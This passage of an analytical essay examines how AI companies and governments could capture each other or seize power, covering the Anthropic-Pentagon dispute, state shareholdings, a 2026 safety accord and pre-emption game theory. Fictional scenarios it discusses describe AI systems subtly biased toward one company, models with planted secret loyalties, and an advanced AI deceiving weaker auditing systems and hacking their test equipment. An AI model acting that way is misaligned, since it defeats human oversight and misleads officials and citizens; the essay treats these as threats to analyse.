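By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the most important decisions about military AI, infrastructure and the redistribution of income. Apex wants to merge with Paradox AI, which would give the merged company 60 per cent of the compute behind American AI. When the president proposes to block the merger, the council's economic models predict that doing so would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the country, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The council's AI is subtly favouring Apex, but less advanced models can't detect this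 bias. Citizens who ask their personal AI advisers about the merger are usually using Apex or Paradox products, which tell them that it serves the national interest.

The merger shows that the president's formal authority no longer gives him real control. He has not lost any legal power, and nobody has threatened him. But the evidence against blocking the merger comes from systems that one of the merging companies built, and he has no equally good system to check it with. Authority and control had already separated in 2029, when the council accepted Apex's advisers without an independent alternative. For three years the government could still have asked Paradox for a second opinion, but the merger removes that option too.

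In this scenario, the US economy has tripled by 2035 while other countries have stagnated. If the tripling began in 2029, the economy grew about 20 per cent a year. A country that started with a quarter of world output would end up with half, so a few executives who steer the council would have great influence well beyond the United States.

Hadshar calls the scenario very stylised, and many things have to go wrong for it to happen. Officials must never insist on a rival system, no employee can expose the bias, and no outside model can become good enough to find it. Competition with China helps explain why officials don't insist on a rival system, because it makes any delay look dangerous. It is less clear why Apex's competitors, who have seats or contracts to lose, would put up with the arrangement for so long.

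### How a state could capture a company

A government can fine a company, restrict its exports, threaten to break it up or cut the power to its data centres. Singh and Reuel add that it could limit the company's access to chips.

A government can put pressure on a company more gently through procurement. Suppose a defence ministry requires any model it buys to follow orders without adding ethical conditions of its own. A company that refuses loses the contract to a competitor. If the government then tells its contractors to use only approved models, the company loses private customers as well, and its investors start to complain. Management may eventually rewrite the model specification even though no official has ordered it to.

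Owning shares in a company can give a government influence over it. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes one purchase that followed pressure from the president. In August 2025, President Trump called on Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chip maker Intel, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later, Trump announced that the government would take a 10 per cent stake in Intel, which he said he had suggested to Tan.

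A shareholder can have more control over a company than the size of its stake suggests. A "golden share" carries special rights, such as a veto over certain decisions, regardless of how much of the company it represents. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025. In 2021, a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director.

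China's ruling party can influence companies without owning shares in them. Chinese law requires companies to let the Communist Party set up branches inside them, and even very successful founders are vulnerable. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, write that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, was detained for months after he angered the party, though many reports at the time said only that he had disappeared from public view. Other founders who see this happen may keep their wealth and titles but avoid any decision the party might dislike.

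A head of state who captured an AI company would gain its models and data centres, but not necessarily its staff. Engineers who disagreed with the new owner could resign, and the models would soon fall behind without them. This protection would disappear if AI took over the engineers' work.

### Facial recognition in China

Beraja and colleagues tested whether a government and its AI suppliers can strengthen each other. They studied facial recognition in China, a much narrower technology than the AI that would help with a coup. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 with the police and other public security bodies. In one, a city police department ordered a system that had to cover at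 least 30 million people. They used software registrations to track what the companies developed.

The researchers first tested whether unrest led to purchases. They compared each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, with itself over time, after removing nationwide changes. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (about 18 more incidents), purchases of facial-recognition AI for public security were about 0.20 standard deviations higher in the next quarter (roughly 0.7 more contracts). The average prefecture signed 1.7 such contracts a quarter.

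Something else, such as rapid economic change, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers looked at unrest they could predict from the weather, which can make it harder to gather a crowd or send out the police. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. This method gave a larger estimated effect, of 0.35 to 0.38.

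The larger estimate is less certain than the published range suggests. The method splits the data at random, and when the researchers repeated it with 100 random starting points, the median effect was 0.24. That is still positive and close to the simpler estimate, so the conclusion that unrest leads to purchases is better supported than any specific effect size.

The purchases also seem to have limited unrest. Weather that favoured unrest increased it less in prefectures that had already bought more facial-recognition AI for public security. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect wealthier or better-run local governments. Agencies that bought more of the AI later hired fewer police and shifted towards higher-skilled desk jobs. A government that did this on a much larger scale would depend on fewer officers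 who might refuse an order.

To find out what the companies gained, the researchers looked at each company's first contract with a public security agency in a place where unrest had recently been above the median. Within two years, the company had produced about 10 more software products (an increase of 48.6 per cent), including more for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting, though exports remained rare, with 176 deals across all the companies. The researchers found no detectable harm to firms without contracts.

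Contracts brought the companies revenue and access to data. A company that trains its software on police footage can use what it learns in products for shops, and later offer the police something better. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers found that government data obtained through contracts stimulated commercial innovation. Beraja and colleagues add that rulers who keep wanting new AI may have more reason to protect its developers' property. That would make a bargain between a ruler and a company less fragile, at least while the ruler needed the company.

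In later work, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions. But governments that were already becoming more repressive would have been more likely to buy the technology, so the imports may not have caused the decline.

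Local officials were protecting an existing regime, not seizing power, and they bought the systems through ordinary contracts. Beraja and colleagues' results show that the state and its suppliers can both benefit from repression without making a secret deal. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its innovation.

### The East India Company

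The East India Company's conquests in India grew out of the kind of bargain that a president and an AI company might make. Elizabeth I gave the Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and later charters allowed it to raise troops and wage war. In return, the Crown got revenue and influence abroad without paying for an army.

In 1757 the East India Company defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey, with help from one of his own commanders, to whom it had promised the throne. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The nawabs kept their title and some formal duties, but the Company had fully captured the state, because it controlled the money and the army. Singh and Reuel note that by the nineteenth century it had a private army, its own structure of government and a tax system.

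The British state took 85 years to take over the Company, and many members of Parliament owned shares in it during that time. In 1773, when the Company was close to bankruptcy, Parliament lent it money and in return supervised it more closely. A law of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board, and laws of 1813 and 1833 ended its trading monopolies. The Crown took over its territory and army in 1858, after a large rebellion in India. This moved the Company's power to the British state but gave the people of India no more say in their own government.

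The comparison between the East India Company and an AI company fails in several ways. The East India Company conquered places thousands of miles from London, some of which belonged to an empire that was already collapsing. It never tried to overthrow the British government, and Parliament could always change its charter. An American AI company that wanted to seize power in the United States would have to overcome the government that controls the land its data centres stand on and the electricity they use.

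An AI company could in some ways be in a stronger position than the East India Company was. Most of the Company's soldiers were Indian, and the rebellion that ended its rule began when some of them mutinied. An AI army would not mutiny for the same reasons, and the company that built it would not need a century to expand. The East India Company's history is therefore more useful for understanding how the nawabs of Bengal lost control than for predicting whether a company could defeat its own government.

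### Public stakes, the accord and the Force

The US government built closer ties with AI companies in 2026 through shareholdings, a voluntary safety accord and a new task force. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out.

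Anthropic announced an alternative in October. It would put 5 per cent of its shares into a "public benefit fund", and its board could add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent increase in the company's value above a baseline, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Shareholders still had to approve the plan. Because Anthropic would own the fund, the plan would share some of the company's wealth without giving the government a say in how the company develops AI.

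As of early December 2026, the federal government has no publicly known stake in any of the three companies, but it has bought into many others. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals since the start of Trump's second term, mostly in chips, minerals and quantum computing. Analysts cited in the article consider the legal authority for many of the deal structures untested. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told CBS News that the administration has made these investments without approval from Congress. On 23 November Trump said he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, but was worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading.

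A government stake in AI companies could help either side gain control of the other. DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams, since it might favour the companies it partly owns. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation. If he is right, a public stake could help the companies capture their regulator. But if the president could use the stake to choose directors, it could help him capture the companies. A fund that only collected dividends would be much less useful to either side, although the government would still profit when the companies did well.

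Trump signed the 29 September accord, titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team make sure the controls work, and hire an independent auditor. A committee of each company's board will review the results. The steps are voluntary, but the text says it may eventually make sense to turn them into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

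The companies agreed on deadlines when they met administration officials on 3 December. By the end of the year they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is therefore too early to judge how well the accord works.

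The controls are partly meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They might also expose a secret loyalty in a model if auditors could examine how the company trained it. But each company hires its own auditor, and the committee consists of the company's own directors, so a chief executive who dominates the board could limit what the auditor and committee see. None of the four steps restricts what a president can ask the companies to build.

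Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the government's personnel office, and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) explains that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

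The Force has commissioned a report on AI risks and is building a system for companies to warn the government about hacks and other incidents. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate AI investigations and serve as the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

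There are good reasons for agencies to work together on AI and for companies to report incidents quickly. But the Force also brings together officials responsible for intelligence, military technology, competition law and federal staffing, all of whom answer to the president. A president who wanted to capture an AI company could use the authority of each of these officials. Publicly, the Force has only told companies to report incidents promptly, correct them properly and take responsibility.

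### Ordinary cooperation and help with a seizure

Most cooperation between governments and AI companies has nothing to do with seizing power. Governments need to buy software, tax profits and find out whether new models are dangerous. An arrangement starts to help someone seize power when it removes other people's ability to check, refuse or reverse what the government or the company does. The same kind of arrangement can be harmless or dangerous depending on its terms.

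| Arrangement | Ordinary version | Version that could help a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice for ministries | Officials compare several suppliers and can switch | One company's AI both gives the advice and evaluates it |
| Military AI | It refuses illegal orders, and outside testers can confirm this | It obeys the president or the supplier's chief executive personally |
| Taxes on AI companies | They are one of several large sources of revenue | They fund most of the state, and the companies use this to block laws |
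| Public shareholdings | An independent fund collects dividends | The president uses the shares to choose executives or change how models behave |
| Incident reports | Legislators and independent experts can also see them | Only the president's staff learn what the models can do |

By this standard, the accord is a weak form of ordinary cooperation. Public stakes could be harmless or dangerous, depending on who votes the shares. The reporting system is harder to judge without knowing who besides the administration will see the reports.

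Contract terms are more useful than motives for telling the two versions apart. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that it is often unclear whether AI companies undermine state power on purpose, and the same is true of officials who make the state dependent on one supplier. Secrecy isn't a reliable sign either, because governments have good reasons to keep some military contracts secret. A legislative committee or a court can still oversee a secret contract if it can read it and order changes. In Hadshar's scenario, the council that ran Project Fortress was classified, and the company it relied on supplied its security systems.

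## How rivalry could restrain or provoke a seizure

Companies and governments that don't combine may watch each other, which could make a seizure of power less likely. An executive who plans one has to hide it from intelligence agencies, and a president who plans one needs AI from executives who might refuse or go to the press. But rivalry could also make a seizure more likely, because each side may decide to act before the other does. Both effects can influence the same two leaders, and which is stronger depends on how much each leader fears the other and how much each can see of the other's actions.

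### Moving first out of fear

To pre-empt a rival is to act first for fear that the rival will otherwise do so. In the decision rule for a single leader, this fear lowers the value of the status quo. Suppose a leader values a successful seizure at 100, a failed one at 0, the present order at 60 and life under a rival's seizure at 10. If the leader thinks the rival will seize power with probability r, doing nothing is worth

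(1 − r) × 60 + r × 10 = 60 − 50r.

Because success is worth 100 and failure 0, the result is also the percentage chance of success above which an attempt pays.

| Feared chance of a rival's seizure | Value of doing nothing | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60% |
| 20% | 50 | 50% |
| 50% | 35 | 35% |
| 80% | 20 | 20% |

Pre-emption is most tempting when a leader expects prison or ruin under the rival. If the leader valued life under the rival at 50 instead of 10, believing that the rival had a 50 per cent chance of seizing power would lower the threshold only to 55 per cent.

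Leaders' fear of each other can also lead both to attempt a seizure. Suppose two leaders each have a 45 per cent chance of success, and whoever moves first settles the matter before the other can act. If each is sure the other will never try, the threshold for an attempt is 60 per cent and neither has a reason to move. If one is sure the other will try, that leader fears a 45 per cent chance of a rival seizure, which lowers the threshold to 37.5 per cent and makes an attempt worthwhile. An attempt becomes worthwhile once a leader thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to try. Two leaders with the same wishes and the same odds could therefore leave each other alone for decades or both attempt a seizure in the same week, depending on what they believe about each other. Soldiers in a military coup face a similar problem, and a false rumour can be enough to change what they do.

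A rival also discourages an attempt by making it less likely to succeed. With these values, every 10 points of fear lower the threshold by 5 points, so a rival who adds 20 points of fear makes an attempt less attractive overall only by cutting the leader's chance of success by more than 10 points. A government that threatens to nationalise a company but cannot see what happens inside it may therefore do more to provoke the chief executive than to restrain him. Inspectors who can see everything but threaten very little would do more to restrain him.

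No leader is known to have used AI to pre-empt a rival's seizure of power, so the best illustration is still fiction. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive plants the secret loyalty because he hears growing calls for oversight and feels he is running out of time to act. He is right about how the government would respond. Later that year, an adviser tells the president that the country would not let private companies control nuclear weapons and should not let them control superhuman AI hackers. The adviser's worry about the company is also justified, because the executive has already planted the secret loyalty.

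### Precautions that look like preparations

A company that fears nationalisation might copy its models to data centres abroad, build its own power supply and give fewer employees access to its best systems. These steps would also help a company that planned to defy the state. A government that fears a company might place officials inside it, draft emergency powers and train its own models, which would also help a president who wanted the AI for himself. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each side makes itself safer in ways that make the other feel less safe.

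The calculation shows how a precaution can backfire. Suppose a president has a 40 per cent chance of seizing power successfully and puts the risk of a company coup at 20 per cent. At that level of risk, an attempt is worthwhile for him only if his chance of success is above 50 per cent, so he does not try. The company then moves its models abroad to protect itself from him. He now puts the risk of a company coup at 50 per cent, which lowers the threshold to 35 per cent and makes an attempt worthwhile.

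A government might come to fear an AI company that had done nothing to provoke it. In his January 2026 essay *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in a data centre. A national security adviser would have to ask whether a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" controlled them. Amodei thinks a competent official would probably tell the head of state that this was the most serious security threat in a century, and possibly ever. A president who received that report about a loyal company might plan to take it over, and executives who heard about the plan might prepare to resist.

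Restraint that the other side can verify reverses the process. If officials can confirm that a company's models have no secret loyalty, and executives can confirm that a president cannot take the company without a court's approval, both have less to fear. If fear falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the threshold rises from 35 back to 50. Promises alone achieve little, since a plotter would make them too. The restraint has to be one that a plotter could not accept without endangering the plot, such as letting inspectors read the training records at any time.

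The timing of oversight also matters, because if a government announces it for next year, anyone who would fail the inspection has a reason to seize power before it starts. The AI Futures Project recommends introducing transparency measures early, so that governments and the public know what is happening inside the companies, and adding tamper-proof oversight of all employees by the time AI can hide its goals. Starting early also helps because fewer people have anything to hide.

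### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought publicly over how the military could use Claude. Neither tried to seize power, but each accused the other of claiming control it should not have. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In this order, the final ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed.

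American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

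In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

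The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, to obtain Claude without the limits. He was thus treating Anthropic as both a danger to the military and indispensable to it. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

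### The ban

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency", with civil and criminal consequences, if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. It was the first American company to receive the label, according to The Economist's *Anthropic’s boss apologises for bashing Pentagon—but still plans to sue* (2026).

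These measures went well beyond ending a contract. The president's order would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, as the court explained (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). Hegseth's announcement would have barred a firm from defence contracting if it ran its customer-service chatbot on Claude.

The government still wanted Anthropic's products. On 4 March, the day the company received its designation letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that is good at finding software flaws. CNBC reported that the Pentagon also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

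### What rival companies did

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He also blamed the dispute on his failure to give Trump "dictator-style praise". Somebody leaked the memo, and he apologised for it in his interview with The Economist, where he said that OpenAI might have improved its terms since. A Microsoft spokesperson said that its customers other than the Pentagon could keep using Anthropic's products.

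Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, took a different position from their employers' sales teams. They filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Technology trade associations, retired senior officers and 149 former judges also filed in support. The trade associations worried that the government could do the same to their members without any findings or process.

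Elon Musk, whose company xAI also competes with Anthropic for customers, has since gained a formal role at the Pentagon. On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel that advises on military technology, and named Musk one of its leaders, under Michael. Watchdog groups are suing over the panel's secrecy, and a federal judge has described its work as "entirely opaque", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*. There is no public evidence that Musk had any part in the dispute, but the panel's secrecy makes this hard to check.

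### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

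In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also held that the law in her case covers only the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the second law does not require bad intent, because it refers to "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The judges accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access a model after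 delivery. They treated the department's failure to follow required procedure as harmless. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

The difference between the two laws explains much of the split, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin pointed out that nobody had called Anthropic untrustworthy until the dispute became public, that the ban came a day after Amodei's statement, and that Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology. The appeals court concluded that the department acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. The company had argued for AI safety for years without being punished, which supports that view.

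The appeals court and Lin also read the same incidents differently. The appeals court gave weight to two of them: researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and the company had reportedly objected to a possible operation. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. On the operation, she found only that an unnamed executive had questioned the use of Claude, and that Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

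As of early December 2026, the broader measures remain blocked, but the designation that the appeals court upheld is in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government only had to win once, because contractors who rely on Claude are now at legal risk either way. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and no decision has been announced. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) expects the court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

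Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock exchange on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The next day, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities.

### A company checking the state, or overruling it

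This can be read as a company checking the state. The two uses Anthropic refused to allow, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, are among those that would most help a president carry out an executive coup. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit if the law has not caught up with what AI can do, or if the president's own lawyers decide what is lawful. Few officials could publicly refuse an order and keep their careers. Anthropic gave up a valuable customer, but by making the disagreement public it let courts and voters consider the issue.

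Anthropic's refusal to allow two military uses of its AI was a weaker check than it looked. A president who was prepared to break the Constitution would also break a software contract, and Anthropic would not have known. The refusal could deny the military a supplier, but it could not stop the military from using another supplier's AI for the same purposes.

On the other reading, an unelected company tried to overrule elected officials. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president, and Congress has not banned the uses he refused to allow. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military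 uses once the armed forces depend on it. The argument becomes stronger as AI does more of an army's work. If companies could switch off or restrict the systems that defend a country, their executives would have some control over its foreign policy, and a later executive might use that power for worse reasons than Amodei did.

The most troubling detail for this side came from Michael, who said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander who has to phone a company during an attack is in a very different position from one who knows in advance how the software may be used. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond the two limits and this offer of exceptions. Michael told CNBC in November that the company also forbids battlefield management and weapons development,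 restrictions much broader than the two limits in the court record.

The two readings are easier to reconcile if we separate declining to sell from controlling a product after the sale. By declining, Anthropic left the government free to buy elsewhere, and it offered to help. Control after the sale would have given the company a real veto, but it had only a contract. The government was equally entitled to stop buying, but it also tried to cut Anthropic off from customers who had nothing to do with the military. Of its actions, this looks most like a state trying to capture a company. The ruling that upheld the designation may have made such pressure easier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* suggests that the government could now use this law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.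 In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Amodei told The Economist that AI was too powerful for either companies or governments to control fully, and that Congress needed to legislate.

The dispute also shows how a precaution can look like a threat. Anthropic presented its limits as protection against misuse of AI, but Hegseth saw them as a grab for control. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", which comes close to describing a secret loyalty. The department later stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery, but told the court that the company might secretly alter one before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy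 judgments. A Trump-aligned think tank has cited Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI in support of the Pentagon, as Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

The department and cloud providers test every new version of Claude before the military uses it, which gave the two sides a way to reduce this suspicion. Lin noted that the government had not explained in its record why such tests would be insufficient. One possible reason is that auditors can miss a planted loyalty, as researchers have found. But the department conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Because no test could settle the question, the government judged the risk by whether it trusted the company.

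### Competition among companies

Competition is a good defence against a company coup as long as no company stays in the lead for long. Competitors also have the skill to notice something wrong and a commercial reason to report it, but they can only audit the leader while they are close behind. In the AI Futures scenario, the other chief executives persuade the government to let their own AI systems examine OpenBrain's. The tests find nothing, because OpenBrain's AI is so far ahead that it can deceive the weaker systems and hack their testing equipment.

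Governments can remove this defence themselves. In the scenario, the president uses the Defense Production Act to pool the country's compute, thinking this will give him control of AI. This sidelines the competitors best placed to expose the plot.

However, competition makes companies a worse check on the state, because a government refused by one company can go to another. If five companies could each do the work and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the government would have a 67 per cent chance of finding a willing one (1 − 0.8⁵). With a single supplier, its chance would be 20 per cent. In practice the companies would not decide independently. A company that had watched Anthropic lose its contracts might be more willing to agree, though the support Anthropic received might also encourage it to refuse.

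The companies could solve this problem by agreeing on common limits. Amodei hopes for something like this and told The Economist that a company with higher standards attracts others to follow. A president would find common limits much harder to get around. But they would also strengthen the complaint about unelected executives, since an elected government that could buy AI only on terms set by the whole industry really would face a private veto. Limits written by a legislature would avoid that objection and bind every supplier.

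Companies may fear each other as well as the state. OpenAI's founders started out worried that Google would get there first. If a chief executive has five competitors and thinks each has a 5 per cent chance of seizing power, the combined risk is about 23 per cent, which lowers the chance of success needed to justify an attempt from 60 per cent to about 49. If six equally matched leaders all tried, each would have at most a 17 per cent chance, which is still far too low. But if they panicked and each became certain that one of the others would win, each would need only a 10 per cent chance, and 17 would be enough. Competition can also weaken the defences inside a company. OpenBrain never made security a priority because it might have slowed progress, and better security might have caught the chief executive.

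### The United States and China

A race with China gives American presidents and executives an excuse to avoid oversight. The fictional chief executive tells officials that oversight would slow the country down, and he uses the discovery of Chinese spies as a cover story when he asks employees for secret access. A president can use the race to justify combining the companies into one project or demanding weapons without limits set by the supplier.

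Foreign conflict also makes judges more cautious. The appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation in April, when the military was fighting Iran and the judges did not want to override its decisions. A long confrontation with China could have a similar effect for years, even without fighting.

But the race also gives American companies some protection. A government that destroys one of its best AI developers helps its foreign rival, which may be one reason officials kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk. This concern about rivals makes nationalisation more likely than closure, because it keeps the company's models and data centres in use. An executive who expects nationalisation still has a motive to act before the government does.

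China can do little to stop a president or an executive from taking over the United States, but it could stop them from then dominating the world. In the AI Futures Project's story, China also has a superintelligent AI, but it is weaker, and China has to accept the American executive's preferred division of the Earth and space. If the two countries' AIs were more evenly matched, neither country could impose terms so easily, but each would have more reason to fear that the other was about to pull ahead.

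The two governments would also find it harder to reassure each other than a government and a company in the same country would. American courts can order Anthropic to hand over documents and can rule against the Pentagon, but no court has that power over both Washington and Beijing. Inspectors from one country would need access to the other's most secret data centres, and what they learned there could help their own side catch up.

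## Safeguards against one that can strengthen the other

If Congress tried to end the fear between companies and the government by putting one firmly in charge of the other, it could remove one danger but increase the other by more. Suppose a country faces a 3 per cent chance of a seizure by a company head and a 5 per cent chance of one by its president. A law that ends the first danger but raises the second to 9 per cent leaves the country worse off. Anyone who proposes a safeguard therefore has to estimate its effect on both dangers.

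### A single national AI project

A single national project would put all of a country's frontier AI development into one organisation that the government runs or closely supervises. Supporters want to end private control of the most powerful systems, protect those systems from theft, and stop domestic companies from neglecting safety to beat each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note with explicitly tentative conclusions, examines how such a project would affect races, security and the concentration of power.

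The security argument for a single project is that it has fewer separate defences that can fail. If each of five companies had a 10 per cent chance per year of losing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to thieves, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A single project with equally good defences would face a 10 per cent risk, and government protection might reduce that further. But the project would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would probably try harder and start sooner. Forethought adds that a big enough project would have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did, and that the government could help several companies with their security instead of merging them. It does not decide which effect is larger.

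The effect on a race with China is also unclear. Pooling American chips would speed up American development, and a country with a longer lead can slow down later without falling behind, when the technology becomes most dangerous. China might respond by pooling its own chips or by trying to hold the Americans back, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause.

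Forethought is more confident about concentration of power. A single project would have no domestic competitor to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would be closer to the White House, because a president can give one project much more attention than five. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralisation is probably bad on balance because it would concentrate power.

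Such a project would probably have to check its own models for secret loyalties, and Davidson and colleagues warn that the AI doing the checking might have the loyalty it was supposed to find. A ministry can use one company's AI to monitor another's if several projects have similar ability. If there were only one project, the army and every ministry would share any flaws or loyalties in its models.

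A national project would weaken the AI executives it left out, but it might strengthen the one whose company supplied its models, as happens in the AI Futures scenario. If officials took real control of the project, the president would gain the frontier models that governments now lack. The law creating the project could not guarantee who would control it and so benefit from it.

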